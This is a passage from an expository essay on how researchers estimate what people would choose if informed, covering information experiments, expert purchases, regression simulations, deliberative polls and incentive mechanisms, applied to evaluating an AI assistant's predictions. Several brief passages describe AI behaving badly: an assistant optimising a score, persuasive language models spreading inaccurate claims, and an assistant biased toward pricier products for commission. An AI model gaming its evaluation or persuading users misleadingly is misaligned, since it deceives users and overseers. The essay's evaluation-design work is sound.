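More generally, if one party makes the decisions and another only suggests alternatives, can an observer work out from the one-sided record who knows more? Babichenko (2026) studied this question mathematically in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*. In his main example, the public sees how a government's policies turn out but never sees the results of the opposition's proposals.

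In each round of the model, a decision-maker and an adviser each name one of several options. The observer sees which options they name and the payoff of the decision-maker's option. One of the two parties knows everything the other knows plus something useful, but the observer doesn't know which. The observer uses a scoring test, which scores each round by a fixed rule and picks a winner from the long-run average. Both parties care only about winning.

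If the decision-maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, a test exists that always identifies the better-informed one in the long run. With two options, the decision-maker gains the round's payoff when their choices match and loses it when they differ. With n options, the loss is the payoff divided by n − 1. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser's choice, which the adviser tries to prevent. To protect its score, the decision-maker has to vary its choices and choose high-paying options less often, because more is at stake on them. A decision-maker that knows more than the adviser can always keep its average score from falling below zero. If the adviser knows more, it can tell when the decision-maker is choosing options in the wrong proportions and can push the average below zero. An average of exactly zero counts as a win for the decision-maker.

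This test can reduce the public's payoff. Suppose both parties know that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1. The decision-maker will choose the better option only one time in ten, so the public will get 1.8 per round on average instead of 9. Babichenko proved that, with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the best achievable payoff, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

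If one party chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general, whichever party goes first. In the proof, the second party can keep its score constant without knowing anything, so a score that depends on the payoff of only one option cannot separate the informed from the ignorant. A test does exist when one option is safe, with a known payoff, and the other is risky, but only if the adviser speaks first. If the decision-maker goes first and wrongly plays safe, an adviser who knows this was a mistake cannot prove it, because nobody sees the payoff the risky option would have given.

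Even when both parties are honest rather than playing to win, it can be impossible to tell from the data which one knows more. Babichenko gives an example with a safe option that yields 2 and a risky one that yields 1 or 3. In a third of the rounds, the decision-maker plays safe while the adviser recommends the risk. He describes one situation in which the adviser knows more and another in which the decision-maker does, and both produce exactly the same pattern of choices and payoffs.

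The impossibility results assume that the roles never change, that the observer doesn't know how much information each party has, and that the parties communicate only through their choices. The main theorems also cover only scoring tests. When the parties choose simultaneously, a more flexible test can identify the better-informed party with probability arbitrarily close to 1 and lose nothing in the long run. It does this by using an ever smaller share of the rounds for identification and rewarding good payoffs in the rest.

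Babichenko's paper is about outcomes, so it applies to an assistant and its user only by analogy. The assistant would be the decision-maker, and Dana, who sees the booking and says she would have preferred the other room, would be the adviser who speaks second. But the payoff in the model is how well the chosen option turns out, and the assistant is meant to predict what Dana would choose if told. Dana also isn't trying to win a contest, though the assistant might behave as if it were if its developer trained it on the score.

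The analogy is probably most useful when the parties also forecast the payoff of the option that the decision-maker takes. The observer can then compare each forecast with the result, and the better-informed party will have the smaller squared error on average. For example, a developer could ask two assistants how Dana will rate the quietness of the room she is about to sleep in. Over many bookings, this would show which assistant knows more about rooms and guests, even without ratings for the rooms that guests turned down. The developer would still have to tell some travellers about the builders to find out whether either assistant can predict what Dana would choose if she knew about them.

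## Giving people the facts and asking again

The most direct way to find out what people would want if they knew a fact is to tell them and see what they choose. Economists who do this usually follow four steps:

1. People choose without the fact.
2. A random group of them receives the information treatment. The others, the control group, read something of similar length that has no bearing on the choice.
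3. Everyone chooses again.
4. The researchers compare how far the two groups moved.

The control group is needed because people sometimes change their answers just because they are asked twice. They may look at the prices more carefully, get bored, or assume that being given something to read means they are expected to reconsider. Suppose 35 in 100 travellers switch to the $130 room after reading about the builders, but 5 in 100 in the control group also switch after reading about the history of hotel lifts. Without the control group, a tester would attribute all 35 switches to the information about the builders.

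The tester can then score an assistant's frozen predictions against the treated group's second choices. Whether those choices should count as the right answers depends on how the treatment affected people besides informing them.

### Light bulbs on a price list

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) asked why so many Americans still bought incandescent light bulbs. The main alternative at the time, the compact fluorescent bulb (CFL), used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long. Buyers may have known this and disliked CFLs anyway, or they may never have worked out the cost.

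The 1,533 participants came from a panel built to represent the US population. Each had $10 to spend and chose between one CFL and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. The researchers didn't mention that either package usually sold for about $4. At one end of the price list the first package was free and the second cost $10, in the middle both cost $4, and at the other end the second package was free.

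The price difference at which someone switches packages shows how much more one is worth to them than the other. A person who takes the CFL when both cost $4, but takes the incandescents once they are $1 cheaper, must value the CFL at $0 to $1 more than the incandescents. Allcott and Taubinsky recorded this as 50 cents.

Participants then read two screens of information and filled in a second list of 15 choices. The researchers then drew one of the 30 choices at random, sent the participant the package they had chosen, and let them keep the change from the $10. Since any choice could be the one drawn, nobody had a reason to misstate their preferences.

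The treatment group's key screen showed that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL, including bulbs and electricity. It had a graph, an audio recording of the text and a quiz question about the $40 difference. The control group's screens looked similar but covered the number of light bulbs in American buildings and trends in total sales, without distinguishing between types of bulb.

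At equal prices, about 77% of the people who had learned the running costs chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information also raised the amount people would pay for the CFL over the incandescents by an average of $2.30, a large increase on the $2.90 they would have paid at the start. An earlier version of the study, Allcott and Taubinsky (2013), *The Lightbulb Paradox*, has the same two figures.

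The 12 points come directly from people's choices, but the $2.30 depends on an extra assumption. Some participants preferred the same package at every price on the list, so the price at which they would switch was beyond its range. Allcott and Taubinsky asked these people to name a price that would change their minds, and assigned all of them the median answer, $15. Assigning $12 instead would lower the average effect to $1.98, and assigning $20 would raise it to $2.83.

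The effect also varied widely between people. Over a third of the treated group raised their valuation of the CFL by $1 to $10, yet 23% still took the incandescents when the prices were equal. An assistant that predicted "anyone who hears about the $40 will want the CFL" would have been wrong about nearly one person in four. These people may have had good reasons, since CFLs take time to warm up and contain mercury.

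Price lists take more work than counting who buys what, but they give a better measure of how much a fact matters. A common shortcut is to estimate what price cut would shift market share as much as the information did. For price differences of up to $1 in the CFL's favour, this estimate was $0.94. But among people whose initial valuations fell in that range, as measured by the price lists, the information raised the value of the CFL by $2.11. The shortcut goes wrong when people differ in how mistaken they are, because a change in market share reflects only the people who switch products.

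### The same facts in a shop

Allcott and Taubinsky also tested the information in four large home improvement stores. Between July and November 2011, research assistants offered customers a discount for taking a short survey on an iPad. For a random half of the 1,087 customers who took part, the iPad also showed the running costs of both types of light bulb, based on how many hours a day the customer expected to use them. The assistants talked these customers through the figures, which added about three minutes, but did not recommend either type. Customers didn't know that they were in an experiment or that anyone would look at what they bought.

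This time the information raised the share of buyers choosing CFLs by only 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.8. The researchers also gave a random half of the customers an extra 20% off CFLs, which raised the share by about 10 points, so not all of them had made up their minds in advance.

One possible explanation is that the stores already displayed information about electricity use, so the control group knew enough. Another is that customers with hundreds of packages to look at and other things to buy forgot or ignored what they had just heard. Also, one sample was national, while the other came from stores in Boston, New York and Washington.

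How to score a predictor here depends on which explanation is right. If the displays had already informed everyone, informed and uninformed choices were the same in those stores, and a predictor that expected a 12-point difference should lose marks. If customers never absorbed the figures, the trial didn't observe informed choices and shouldn't count against any prediction. Asking customers about running costs as they left might have settled the question.

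### Informing people and doing nothing else

To treat the second choice as what people want when informed, Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that their treatment was a "pure nudge", meaning that it informs everyone who was uninformed, draws their full attention to energy costs and has no other effect. They called the assumption "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach" but regarded it as a useful approximation. The screen raised the CFL's share by 12 points whether or not the assumption holds, but the assumption is needed to interpret those 12 points as how many more people would want a CFL if they knew the facts.

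The policy conclusion can depend on the pure nudge assumption. Under that assumption, Allcott and Taubinsky estimated that the best subsidy for CFLs was about $3 and that banning incandescents would cause a net loss of $0.44 per package sold. But if people's true mistakes were at least 1.69 times as large as the treatment implied, a ban would do more good than harm.

Even after learning about the $40, a surprisingly large number of people valued the two packages almost equally, which suggests that the treatment may have missed something. If they were counting the full saving, they would have to dislike CFLs by almost exactly $40, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Perhaps they expected to break or throw out the bulb early, or perhaps a saving of a few cents a week never feels like $40, even when someone clearly adds it up.

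If the second explanation is right, the information didn't correct the mistake. That is a serious problem when deciding whether to ban a product, but less serious when scoring an assistant, because someone who knows about the $40 and doesn't care has still made an informed choice.

The test still works only if people understood the facts and nothing else about the treatment swayed them. Either condition can fail in several ways, some of which make a fact look more important than it is and others less important.

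### Pleasing the researcher and standing by the first answer

People in experiments often try to work out what the researcher wants. A traveller who has just read about builders next to the cheap hotel can easily guess that the researcher wants them to choose a different one, and may do so to be helpful. This probably exaggerates the effect of the information, although a contrary person might choose the cheap hotel instead.

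Allcott and Taubinsky checked in three ways whether participants were responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. Some of the treated participants read about mercury and warm-up time as well as running costs, which gave them less reason to think the researchers were promoting CFLs. The treatment effect was only $0.35 larger among those who hadn't read these negative facts. The researchers also asked participants what they thought the study was about, and the answers varied widely. Finally, they used a questionnaire that measures how much people adapt their behaviour to social cues. People who scored high on it did not respond more strongly to the information.

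This is reassuring but hardly conclusive. The $0.35 estimate has a margin of error of about $1.10, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one worth well over a dollar. The comparison also mixes two effects, since learning about mercury could reduce people's interest in CFLs regardless of what they thought the researchers wanted.

The habit of standing by a first answer has the opposite effect, making the fact seem to matter less than it does. A traveller who chose the $90 room ten minutes ago may stick with it to avoid looking indecisive. To check for this, Allcott and Taubinsky had some participants skip the first price list and go straight to the information. If the others had held back to stay consistent with their first answers, the participants who skipped the list should have valued the CFL more. They valued it $0.44 less, a difference well within the margin of error.

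Skipping the first choice is an easy way to keep it from influencing the second, but then the tester can't see how far each person moved. Allcott and Taubinsky used both versions, which let them measure individual changes for most participants and check whether asking first distorted those changes.

### True statements that mislead

Giving people accurate facts can still leave them worse informed. In *Information Nudges, Subsidies, and Crowding Out of Attention*, Rodemeier and Löschel (2023) randomly assigned more than 640,000 visitors to the German site of one of Europe's largest online lighting retailers to see one of two banners or none. The first banner stated that an LED bulb uses 90% less electricity than an incandescent bulb. The second added that this saves the average user about €11 a year.

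A banner that gave only the percentage raised demand for LEDs by 24%, but the increase disappeared when the banner also gave the amount in euros. A tester's conclusion about whether informed customers want many more LEDs would therefore have depended on which banner the tester used.

These estimates are fairly rough, because fewer than 30,000 of the visitors bought anything. An earlier version of the paper, *The Welfare Effects of Persuasion and Taxation* (Rodemeier and Löschel, 2020), also averaged the results over groups who saw various discounts. There, the percentage alone had no clear effect, while the banner with the euro figure reduced LED purchases by 13%. By either method, people bought fewer LEDs when they saw the euro figure as well as the percentage.

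A follow-up survey of 765 visitors suggests why. Without a banner, people thought on average that replacing an incandescent bulb with an LED would save them €52.71 a year, nearly five times the true average of about €11. Reading that LEDs save 90% raised this estimate by about €9, so a true statement made people's estimates less accurate. The choice of which facts to give can therefore bias the result toward either option.

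Either banner also made customers respond much less to discounts, by up to 60% for discounts on LEDs, an effect a pure nudge would not have. Rodemeier and Löschel think the most likely reason is that the information drew attention away from the prices. A prominent warning about the builders might similarly lead Dana to overlook the extra $40, and she would then choose the quieter room with less of the relevant information in mind than the tester assumed.

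### Misunderstanding

Even the more informative banner did not inform people very well. Visitors who had just read that the average saving was about €11 estimated their own at around €43 on average. Some of them may have answered carelessly, since they earned nothing for accuracy, and a few very high guesses can pull up an average. Actual savings also differ, though Rodemeier and Löschel calculate that most were within €10 of the average. But the survey is hard to reconcile with the 2020 version's assumption that this banner fully informed customers about energy costs.

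The American participants had more help and still struggled. Only 64% answered the quiz question correctly at the first attempt, although the answer was on the same screen. After they were given a second attempt and, if necessary, the answer, 89% had typed $40. In a survey after the second price list, about 30% of the treated group gave roughly the right figure for the saving. The information had a 34% larger effect on these people than on the treated group as a whole.

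Misunderstanding usually makes a fact look less important than it is, because people who misunderstand it go on choosing as if nobody had told them. But scoring a predictor only on people who remembered the figure would be a mistake. They weren't randomly assigned to remember it, and they may have paid attention because they already cared about electricity bills.

People sometimes understand a fact but don't draw the conclusion from it. Evdokimova studied headache and migraine pills in *Information Distortion in Label Design in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market*. Excedrin Extra Strength and Excedrin Migraine, for example, have identical formulations but can differ in price by 20%. Participants looked at three boxes and picked the two they thought would work most similarly. When the choice was between two boxes with the same drug and two with the same symptom on the label, 42% of answers were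 the pair with the same symptom.

Evdokimova then tried three ways of correcting this: a note on the box listing other products with the same active ingredients, a note stating that the products are equally effective, and a brochure to read before shopping. Based on the changed beliefs, a model of the market gave average savings per consumer of $0.56 for the ingredient note, $1.09 for the statement of equal effectiveness, and $0.83 for the brochure. A pharmacist would learn the same thing from either note, but many shoppers apparently would not. Nobody observes what fully informed shoppers would buy, so Evdokimova could not directly measure how close even the best of the three brought shoppers to those choices.

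Testers can at least ask people what they believe after the treatment. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average effect of a label isn't enough to judge whether it helps people, because it also matters whether the label makes their mistakes more or less varied. If some people overestimate a saving and others underestimate it, good information should lower the first group's estimates and raise the second group's. The light bulb screen reduced the spread of beliefs about savings. A message that raises everyone's estimates, including those that were already too high, looks more like advertising.

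### When an AI explains the facts

An AI system could reduce misunderstanding by explaining the facts and answering questions. Dana could ask how close the builders are and whether the room faces the street. But the tester would then lose control of the treatment, because each traveller would read something different, and the system might argue for one of the rooms.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. So a conversation can seem highly informative and change many minds while leaving people with more false beliefs than they started with.

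Checking every claim would catch false ones, but not a misleading selection of true ones like the 90% saving. A better test would randomly assign travellers to either the conversation or a fixed page of the same facts, checked by someone unconnected with the system. If many more people switch to the $130 room after the conversation than after reading the page, the tester should find out whether they understood the noise better or just heard a stronger case for switching. Asking both groups how loud they expect the room to be and what it costs would help to tell which happened.

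This comparison matters most when the same assistant makes the prediction and delivers the information, because its measured accuracy may then partly reflect how well it persuades people.

### Facts that take weeks to learn

People can learn some facts only by living with a choice, and researchers can sometimes give them that experience. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked American Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Among those who would do it for less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate and used the rest as a control group.

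After the four weeks, the people who had stayed off Facebook put a lower value on it than the control group did. They also kept using it less after the payments stopped, and they reported slightly higher well-being. On one reading, they had been mistaken about what life without Facebook would be like, and the second valuation is closer to their informed preference. An assistant that had predicted "you would miss it less than you think" would have been right about the average participant.

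Four weeks away from Facebook can change people as well as inform them. Someone who has lost the habit of checking it may want it less without having learned anything about its value. Facebook may also be worth less to them if their friends have started arranging things elsewhere. And people who have just accepted money to stay away might name a lower price the next time because they want to appear consistent, or because the first payment gave them an idea of the going rate. The control group rules out explanations that apply to everyone, such as the end of the election campaign, but not these.

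Following people for longer might help show whether they had learned something lasting about Facebook or only lost a habit. If they had learned something, their valuations should stay low even after months of using it again, whereas a lost habit should return and bring their valuations back up. The result also leaves out everyone who wanted more than $102 to take part, who may well have had better reasons for staying on Facebook.

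Telling people and asking again works best for a single fact that someone can check and that bears on a real choice people can make within a few minutes. The running cost of a light bulb is close to ideal, and the presence of builders next to a hotel is nearly as good. The tester can verify the fact, ask whether people understood it, try another wording on a different random group, and finish the test before the participants change much.

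The method is weakest for choices with long or life-changing consequences, such as whether to have a major operation. A researcher can show a patient the survival rates and ask again, but cannot have them live through six months of recovery before asking.

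## Estimating the informed preferences of a group

A patient deciding whether to have an operation doesn't know what the recovery will be like, but other patients have already been through it. When someone lacks a fact, other people usually know it, and their choices are evidence about what an informed person would want. Researchers have compared informed people's choices with everyone else's and built statistical models to estimate what the whole public would choose if informed. They have also brought samples of the public together to study an issue for a weekend, and designed payments that give people a reason to inform themselves. These methods produce figures for groups, such as "55% would want B", and each figure depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

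### Shoppers who already know

A bottle of 100 Bayer aspirin once cost $6.29 on the website of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, while CVS's own aspirin, with the same active ingredient and dosage, cost $1.99. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014) studied whether people who pay the higher price are making a mistake. They looked at what pharmacists buy for themselves, without informing anyone about the products.

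The data came from a panel of American households that scanned the barcodes of their shopping between 2004 and 2011. Surveys asked members of these households for their occupations and had them pick the active ingredient of five well-known headache remedies from a list. The average respondent identified 59% of the ingredients correctly, and pharmacists identified 89%. The average household chose a national brand over a store brand 26% of the time, and pharmacists did so 9% of the time. The 9% may overstate how often pharmacists prefer a national brand, because shops run out of their own brands and other members of the household shop too. Among the 22 pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%.

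To treat these choices as a guide to what other shoppers would want if informed, Bronnenberg and colleagues had to assume that a national brand is truly worth the same to pharmacists and other shoppers. The brand can still be worth something extra, since Bayer might be more reliable or its familiar box might be a comfort. But pharmacists have to judge any real advantages correctly, and everyone else has to value them just as much. If pharmacists simply care less about a familiar box, the 9% applies only to pharmacists.

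Nobody can observe how much a familiar box is worth to someone, so the researchers looked for signs that the two groups differ in other ways. They compared people shopping at the same chain, in the same area and in the same quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. The share of store brands was still 15 percentage points higher for pharmacists and physicians. Lawyers, who are highly educated but have no medical training, bought fewer store brands than physicians did. The difference also remained among people who weren't currently working, so staff discounts and free samples probably don't explain it. Healthcare workers chose much the same active ingredients and types of pill as everyone else, which suggests that they have similar tastes in medicine. If their tastes do differ, Bronnenberg and colleagues expect them to care more about quality, which would make them more likely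 to choose national brands if those were better.

Thrift is less likely to distort a comparison of occupations than a comparison of what people know, because a wish to save money on aspirin rarely leads someone to become a pharmacist. Shoppers who could name all five ingredients bought store brands nearly 85% of the time, against just over 60% for those who could name none. But thrifty people may read labels because they are looking for a cheaper product, in which case thrift explains both their knowledge and their purchases.

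The method doesn't always favour the cheaper product. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average consumer. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. If an assistant replaced every branded item with the store's own, the experts' purchases would give some support for the switch on aspirin but very little on most groceries.

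Believing in a brand of headache pill, however, may make it work better. If so, a shopper who learned that the two products were identical might switch to the store brand, as the assistant predicted, and get less relief.

Pharmacists also know which facts matter and how to choose a medicine, and Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that their own estimates include the effects of this knowledge. So the 9% is closer to what shoppers would do with a pharmacist's training than to what they would do after reading that the ingredients are the same. Evdokimova's experiments with labels on similar pills suggest that the two can be quite different.

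If we used airline crews as the experts for Dana's booking, we would probably overestimate how many ordinary travellers would give up $40 for a quiet night. Crews stay in many hotels and soon learn which ones are noisy, but a pilot with an early flight needs sleep more than most travellers do, and the airline may be paying.

### Simulating an informed public

Political scientists have a similar problem with votes and opinions. According to *Considered Opinions*, a study of public deliberation in Britain, about half of an American sample typically can't place the two main parties on an issue, or puts the Republicans to the left of the Democrats. Counting only the views of the well informed wouldn't show what the rest would think if informed, because the two groups also tend to differ in income and education.

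Larry Bartels, in 1996, and Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, tried to remove those differences with regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. The data are survey answers, a score K for each person's political knowledge, running from 0 to 1, and a list X of characteristics such as age, income, race and religion. Bartels's model for votes can be written as:

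Probability of voting Republican = Φ[K × (β₁·X) + (1 − K) × (β₀·X)]

Here β₁·X is a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, whose weights describe how those characteristics relate to the votes of fully informed people. β₀·X is the corresponding sum for people with no information. Someone whose knowledge score, K, is 0.7 gets 70% of the first sum plus 30% of the second, and Φ converts the result into a probability. After estimating both sets of weights, the researcher sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves X unchanged, and recalculates each person's probability. The average of these new probabilities is the simulated informed vote. Althaus used a closely related model for opinions on policy.

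In a simplified example, half of a town's residents rent their homes and half own them, and the council wants to build a bypass. Among renters, support is 40% for those who know least about local politics and 60% for those who know most. Among owners, the figures are 50% and 45%. If everyone's knowledge is midway between the extremes, a survey will show about 49% support. The simulation gives every renter a 60% chance of supporting the bypass and every owner a 45% chance, so informed support is 52.5%. If most of the best-informed residents are owners, counting only their views would give a figure below 52.5%.

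Bartels applied his model to six presidential elections. He later wrote in *The Irrational Electorate*, in The Wilson Quarterly, that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between the choices they would have made if fully informed and those they would have made by tossing a coin. Althaus studied policy questions from American surveys in 1988 and 1992 and found that the public could look more progressive than an informed public on some issues and more conservative on others.

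In a 2003 book, Althaus also measured how far opinions moved. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reports that the average difference between actual and simulated opinion was 12.8 percentage points for individuals but 6.5 for the public as a whole, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. Ahlstrom-Vij ran a similar simulation of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using survey data on 2,194 people who had answered six questions about politics. In the simulation, support for Remain rose from 49.4% to 54.5%.

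These figures estimate informed preferences only if uninformed people who learned more would come to think like informed people with the same recorded characteristics. In the example, the renters who know little about local politics might dislike meetings and change of any kind. If so, teaching them about the bypass wouldn't make them think like the renters who go to every council meeting.

Adding more characteristics to X to address this problem can remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. If X includes people's attitudes to traffic, and learning about the bypass changes those attitudes, then holding them fixed hides some of the effect of what they learned. Ahlstrom-Vij would include party loyalty and religion, which are central to a person's political identity, but leave out authoritarian dispositions, because what people learn may affect whether they act on such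 a disposition. That argument is reasonable, but if people with authoritarian dispositions also happen to follow politics less, the simulation will count some of the difference in temperament as an effect of information.

Following the same people over time avoids part of this difficulty. Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, matched American voters who were alike at the start of an election campaign and compared those whose level of political information then changed with those whose level did not. In September the two groups intended to vote differently, but by election day the difference was no longer statistically significant. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted. Sekhon argues that in an established democracy, parties, interest groups and the campaign itself give inattentive people enough cues to vote as attentive people do.

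If that is right, much of what the regressions find for American elections may come from the kind of people who are well informed rather than from what they know. But the two approaches don't measure quite the same thing, because someone who learns something during a campaign still knows much less than the fully informed voter in Bartels's model.

Sekhon also distinguishes between questions about one voter and questions about the whole electorate. Researchers can investigate "how would Jane have voted if she were better informed?" by finding someone like Jane who did become better informed. They can't use this method for "who would have won if everyone were well informed?", because candidates and newspapers would behave differently with such an electorate. Similarly, if every traveller in the hotel case knew about the builders, the cheaper hotel would probably have to charge less than $90,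 and Dana would then face a different choice.

### The argument over a tax cut

A model can also be wrong if it assumes that information changes everyone's preferences in the same direction. In 2005, Bartels examined why so many Americans had supported President Bush's 2001 tax cut. He found that, other things being equal, people whom interviewers had rated as better informed were less likely to support it, and concluded that the plurality in favour was "entirely attributable to simple ignorance".

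Lupia, Levine and colleagues (2006), in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant?"*, reanalysed the same survey. Bartels's regression had a single number for the effect of information on everybody, so they ran separate regressions for liberals and conservatives, and again for Democrats and Republicans. More information went with much lower support among liberals and Democrats, but had no statistically significant effect among conservatives or Republicans. The raw percentages show the same split:

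| Interviewer's rating of the person's political information | Liberals who supported the tax cut | Conservatives who supported the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Average or below | 51% | 82% |
| Fairly high | 41% | 85% |
| Very high | 37% | 88% |

Lupia and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Suppose people learned that the tax cut would speed up long-term growth and increase inequality in the short run. A conservative and a liberal could both believe this and weigh it differently without either making a mistake.

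In his 2007 reply, *Homer Gets a Warm Hug*, Bartels accepted that well-informed conservatives strongly supported the tax cut but denied that this refuted his claim. He argued that their analysis, like his, implied that a fully informed public would have been lukewarm at best, because support among liberals would have fallen so far. He added that people's reasons for their opinions are sometimes misinformed, and that social scientists should be free to point this out.

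Bartels is right that a difference between liberals and conservatives doesn't settle what would happen to total support, but the estimate of that total is quite sensitive to the method. If every liberal and conservative in the table had answered like the best-informed members of their own camp, overall support would have stayed at about 69%, because the small rise among the more numerous conservatives would have offset most of the fall among liberals. The regressions, which also adjust for income and use ratings from a second interview, imply a much larger drop. The claim that ignorance explains all of the support for the tax cut therefore needs stronger evidence.

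The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the 1996 model of elections, which lets the effect of information vary with each recorded characteristic. But the objection is a good reason to be wary of any assistant that has learned one general rule, such as "people who find out about the noise want to move", because the live band in the hotel bar attracts some informed travellers and drives others away.

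### A weekend of briefing

James Fishkin's method, the deliberative poll, informs people instead of simulating them. What UK Thinks' *What is deliberative polling?* describes the procedure:

1. A random, representative sample of the population answers a survey on some issues.
2. The organisers invite these people to an event and divide them into small groups, each with a trained moderator.
3. The groups discuss the issues with the help of balanced briefing materials from a panel of experts.
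4. Each group puts questions to the panel.
5. Participants answer the original questions again.

Some polls add another questionnaire when people arrive. As openDemocracy explained for one such event, the change from the first interview to the end of the weekend measures the effect of the whole process, including any reading and talking people did after being invited. The change from arrival to the end measures what the weekend added. Neither comparison excludes the effect of other events in the same period, such as a news scandal, so a careful organiser would also question people who stayed at home.

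The method assumes that the people who agree to attend for a weekend still resemble the public, and that they change their minds because of what they learn. But they also spend two days with strangers, and a confident speaker may sway a group without informing anyone. An experiment in which each person reads a page of facts on their own avoids this, but participants learn far less.

Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, has nearly the opposite worry, that the weekend does too little. On this view, being informed means having a large stock of political knowledge and the habits of thought that go with it, which nobody acquires in a few days. How much this matters depends on the target. A weekend is too short to show how lifelong followers of politics would vote. For an assistant, the target is usually the same person with certain facts added, so adding an expert's habits of thought would be a mistake.

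Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, estimated the same people's informed opinions in two ways, by regression and from a deliberative poll. The estimates were broadly similar. With both methods, political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences, but opposing changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall effect on collective opinion was modest. Collective opinion did shift substantially on a significant minority of issues.

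This agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. A regression can attribute effects of temperament to knowledge, which is much less of a risk when the same person answers before and after. The moderators and briefing papers at a weekend event can sway people, but they have no influence on an ordinary survey. However, when individual changes cancel out, both methods will give a figure close to the original one, so they would agree even if both had missed something. Agreement on the issues where opinion moved a lot is stronger evidence. Sturgis concluded only that the results lend "some" support to both methods, which seems about right.

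A deliberative poll could also test a language model. The tester would give the model each participant's first answers and the briefing materials, record its predictions of the final answers, and then compare them with the actual ones. The model should predict better than a simple baseline that assumes everyone will repeat their first answers. Collective opinion usually moves only a little, so this baseline will often come close to the group's final figures. The poll should also be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may reproduce published results instead of predicting them.

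### Paying people to find out

All of these methods need someone who already knows the facts, either to make the choices or to write the briefing. Camara and colleagues ask whether a researcher could instead pay people to find out for themselves what something is worth to them.

They start from a standard way of measuring what people would pay, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism. Each person states the most they would pay for a product, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone whose stated maximum is at least that price buys the product at that price. The stated maximum affects whether people buy but not what they pay, so they have no reason to misstate what they think the product is worth. But they may have little idea what it is worth, and finding out takes effort.

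Camara and colleagues add a step in which people bet on the average figure that everyone will state, before stating their own. Accurate predictions earn a bonus, set by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best by reporting what they really expect. The researcher can make the bonus as large as necessary. The average stated figure is then used as the estimate.

Paying people a bonus for predicting other people's answers can make them think harder about their own. Suppose a hotel chain planning soundproofed rooms asks travellers what such a room would be worth to them, and nobody yet knows how well the soundproofing works. If the other participants investigate, their figures will be high if it works and low if it doesn't. A traveller who wants the bonus then has to investigate too, and one way to predict what others will say is to work out what the room would be worth to her.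 With a large enough bonus, people keep learning until their remaining mistakes are unrelated to one another. Some will still overestimate the room's value and others will underestimate it, but in a large group these mistakes cancel out in the average.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives two guarantees about the estimate as the number of participants grows. There are two because the same rules can lead to more than one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by acting differently on their own. In a favourable equilibrium, the estimate is as good as if all participants had known their true values and reported them honestly. In every equilibrium, it is at least as good as the estimate of someone who knew what the participants believed at the outset but couldn't ask them anything. The second guarantee covers cases where the bet fails to motivate anyone. If all the travellers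 state the same conventional guess, they can all predict the average and collect the bonus without learning anything. The researcher then learns nothing new but isn't misled. The ordinary BDM mechanism doesn't provide even the second guarantee.

The guarantee is for the average, which can be right even when the individual figures are wrong. Suppose that half of all travellers would pay $20 extra for a soundproofed room if they knew what it was like, and the other half would pay $50. Travellers know about this split but not which half they belong to, and finding out takes effort, so they all state $35. The average is exactly right. But if the hotel charges $40 extra, half of the informed travellers would pay it, whereas nobody would according to the stated figures. A hotel relying on those figures would charge $35, although it would earn most from informed travellers by charging $50.

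A bigger bonus wouldn't help, since everyone already predicts $35 correctly. A bet on how many people will state at least $40 wouldn't help either, because everyone would correctly predict that nobody will. Someone who had run no experiment and knew only about the even split would have forecast demand perfectly, so in this case the mechanism does worse than not asking. Theorem 2 shows that the difficulty extends beyond bets. When the researcher's measure of error differs meaningfully from the squared error that suits averages, no mechanism can guarantee that every equilibrium gives an estimate at least as good as one from prior knowledge alone. This holds even though the researcher in the model can recruit any number of people and spend any amount.

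Unfortunately, a tester checking an assistant usually needs to know the share of people who would want an option at a given price. The average value of a quiet room doesn't show how many travellers would pay $40 for one. Theorem 2 means that no payment scheme can rule out a bad estimate of that share, though not every estimate will be bad.

Camara and colleagues obtain a more positive result for a committee choosing between two options for everybody. The members bet on the margin of the vote and then vote, and the majority decides. Under strong simplifying assumptions, this picks the option with the greater total value in favourable equilibria, and in the others it does no worse than choosing on prior knowledge.

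The model also assumes that people can find out how much they value an option by spending a finite amount of time or money. That is plausible for a hotel room or a piece of software, but not for parenthood.

### Checking an assistant against a group figure

A group estimate is more useful for showing that an assistant predicts badly than that it predicts well. Suppose an assistant predicts that 400 of 1,000 shoppers would want a national-brand headache remedy if informed, but the pharmacists' 9% is the right figure for these shoppers. Then only 90 would want it, so at least 310 of the predictions are wrong. The tester can't tell which ones, but does know that the assistant is biased towards the more expensive product, which would be important to know if the assistant's owner earned a commission on sales.

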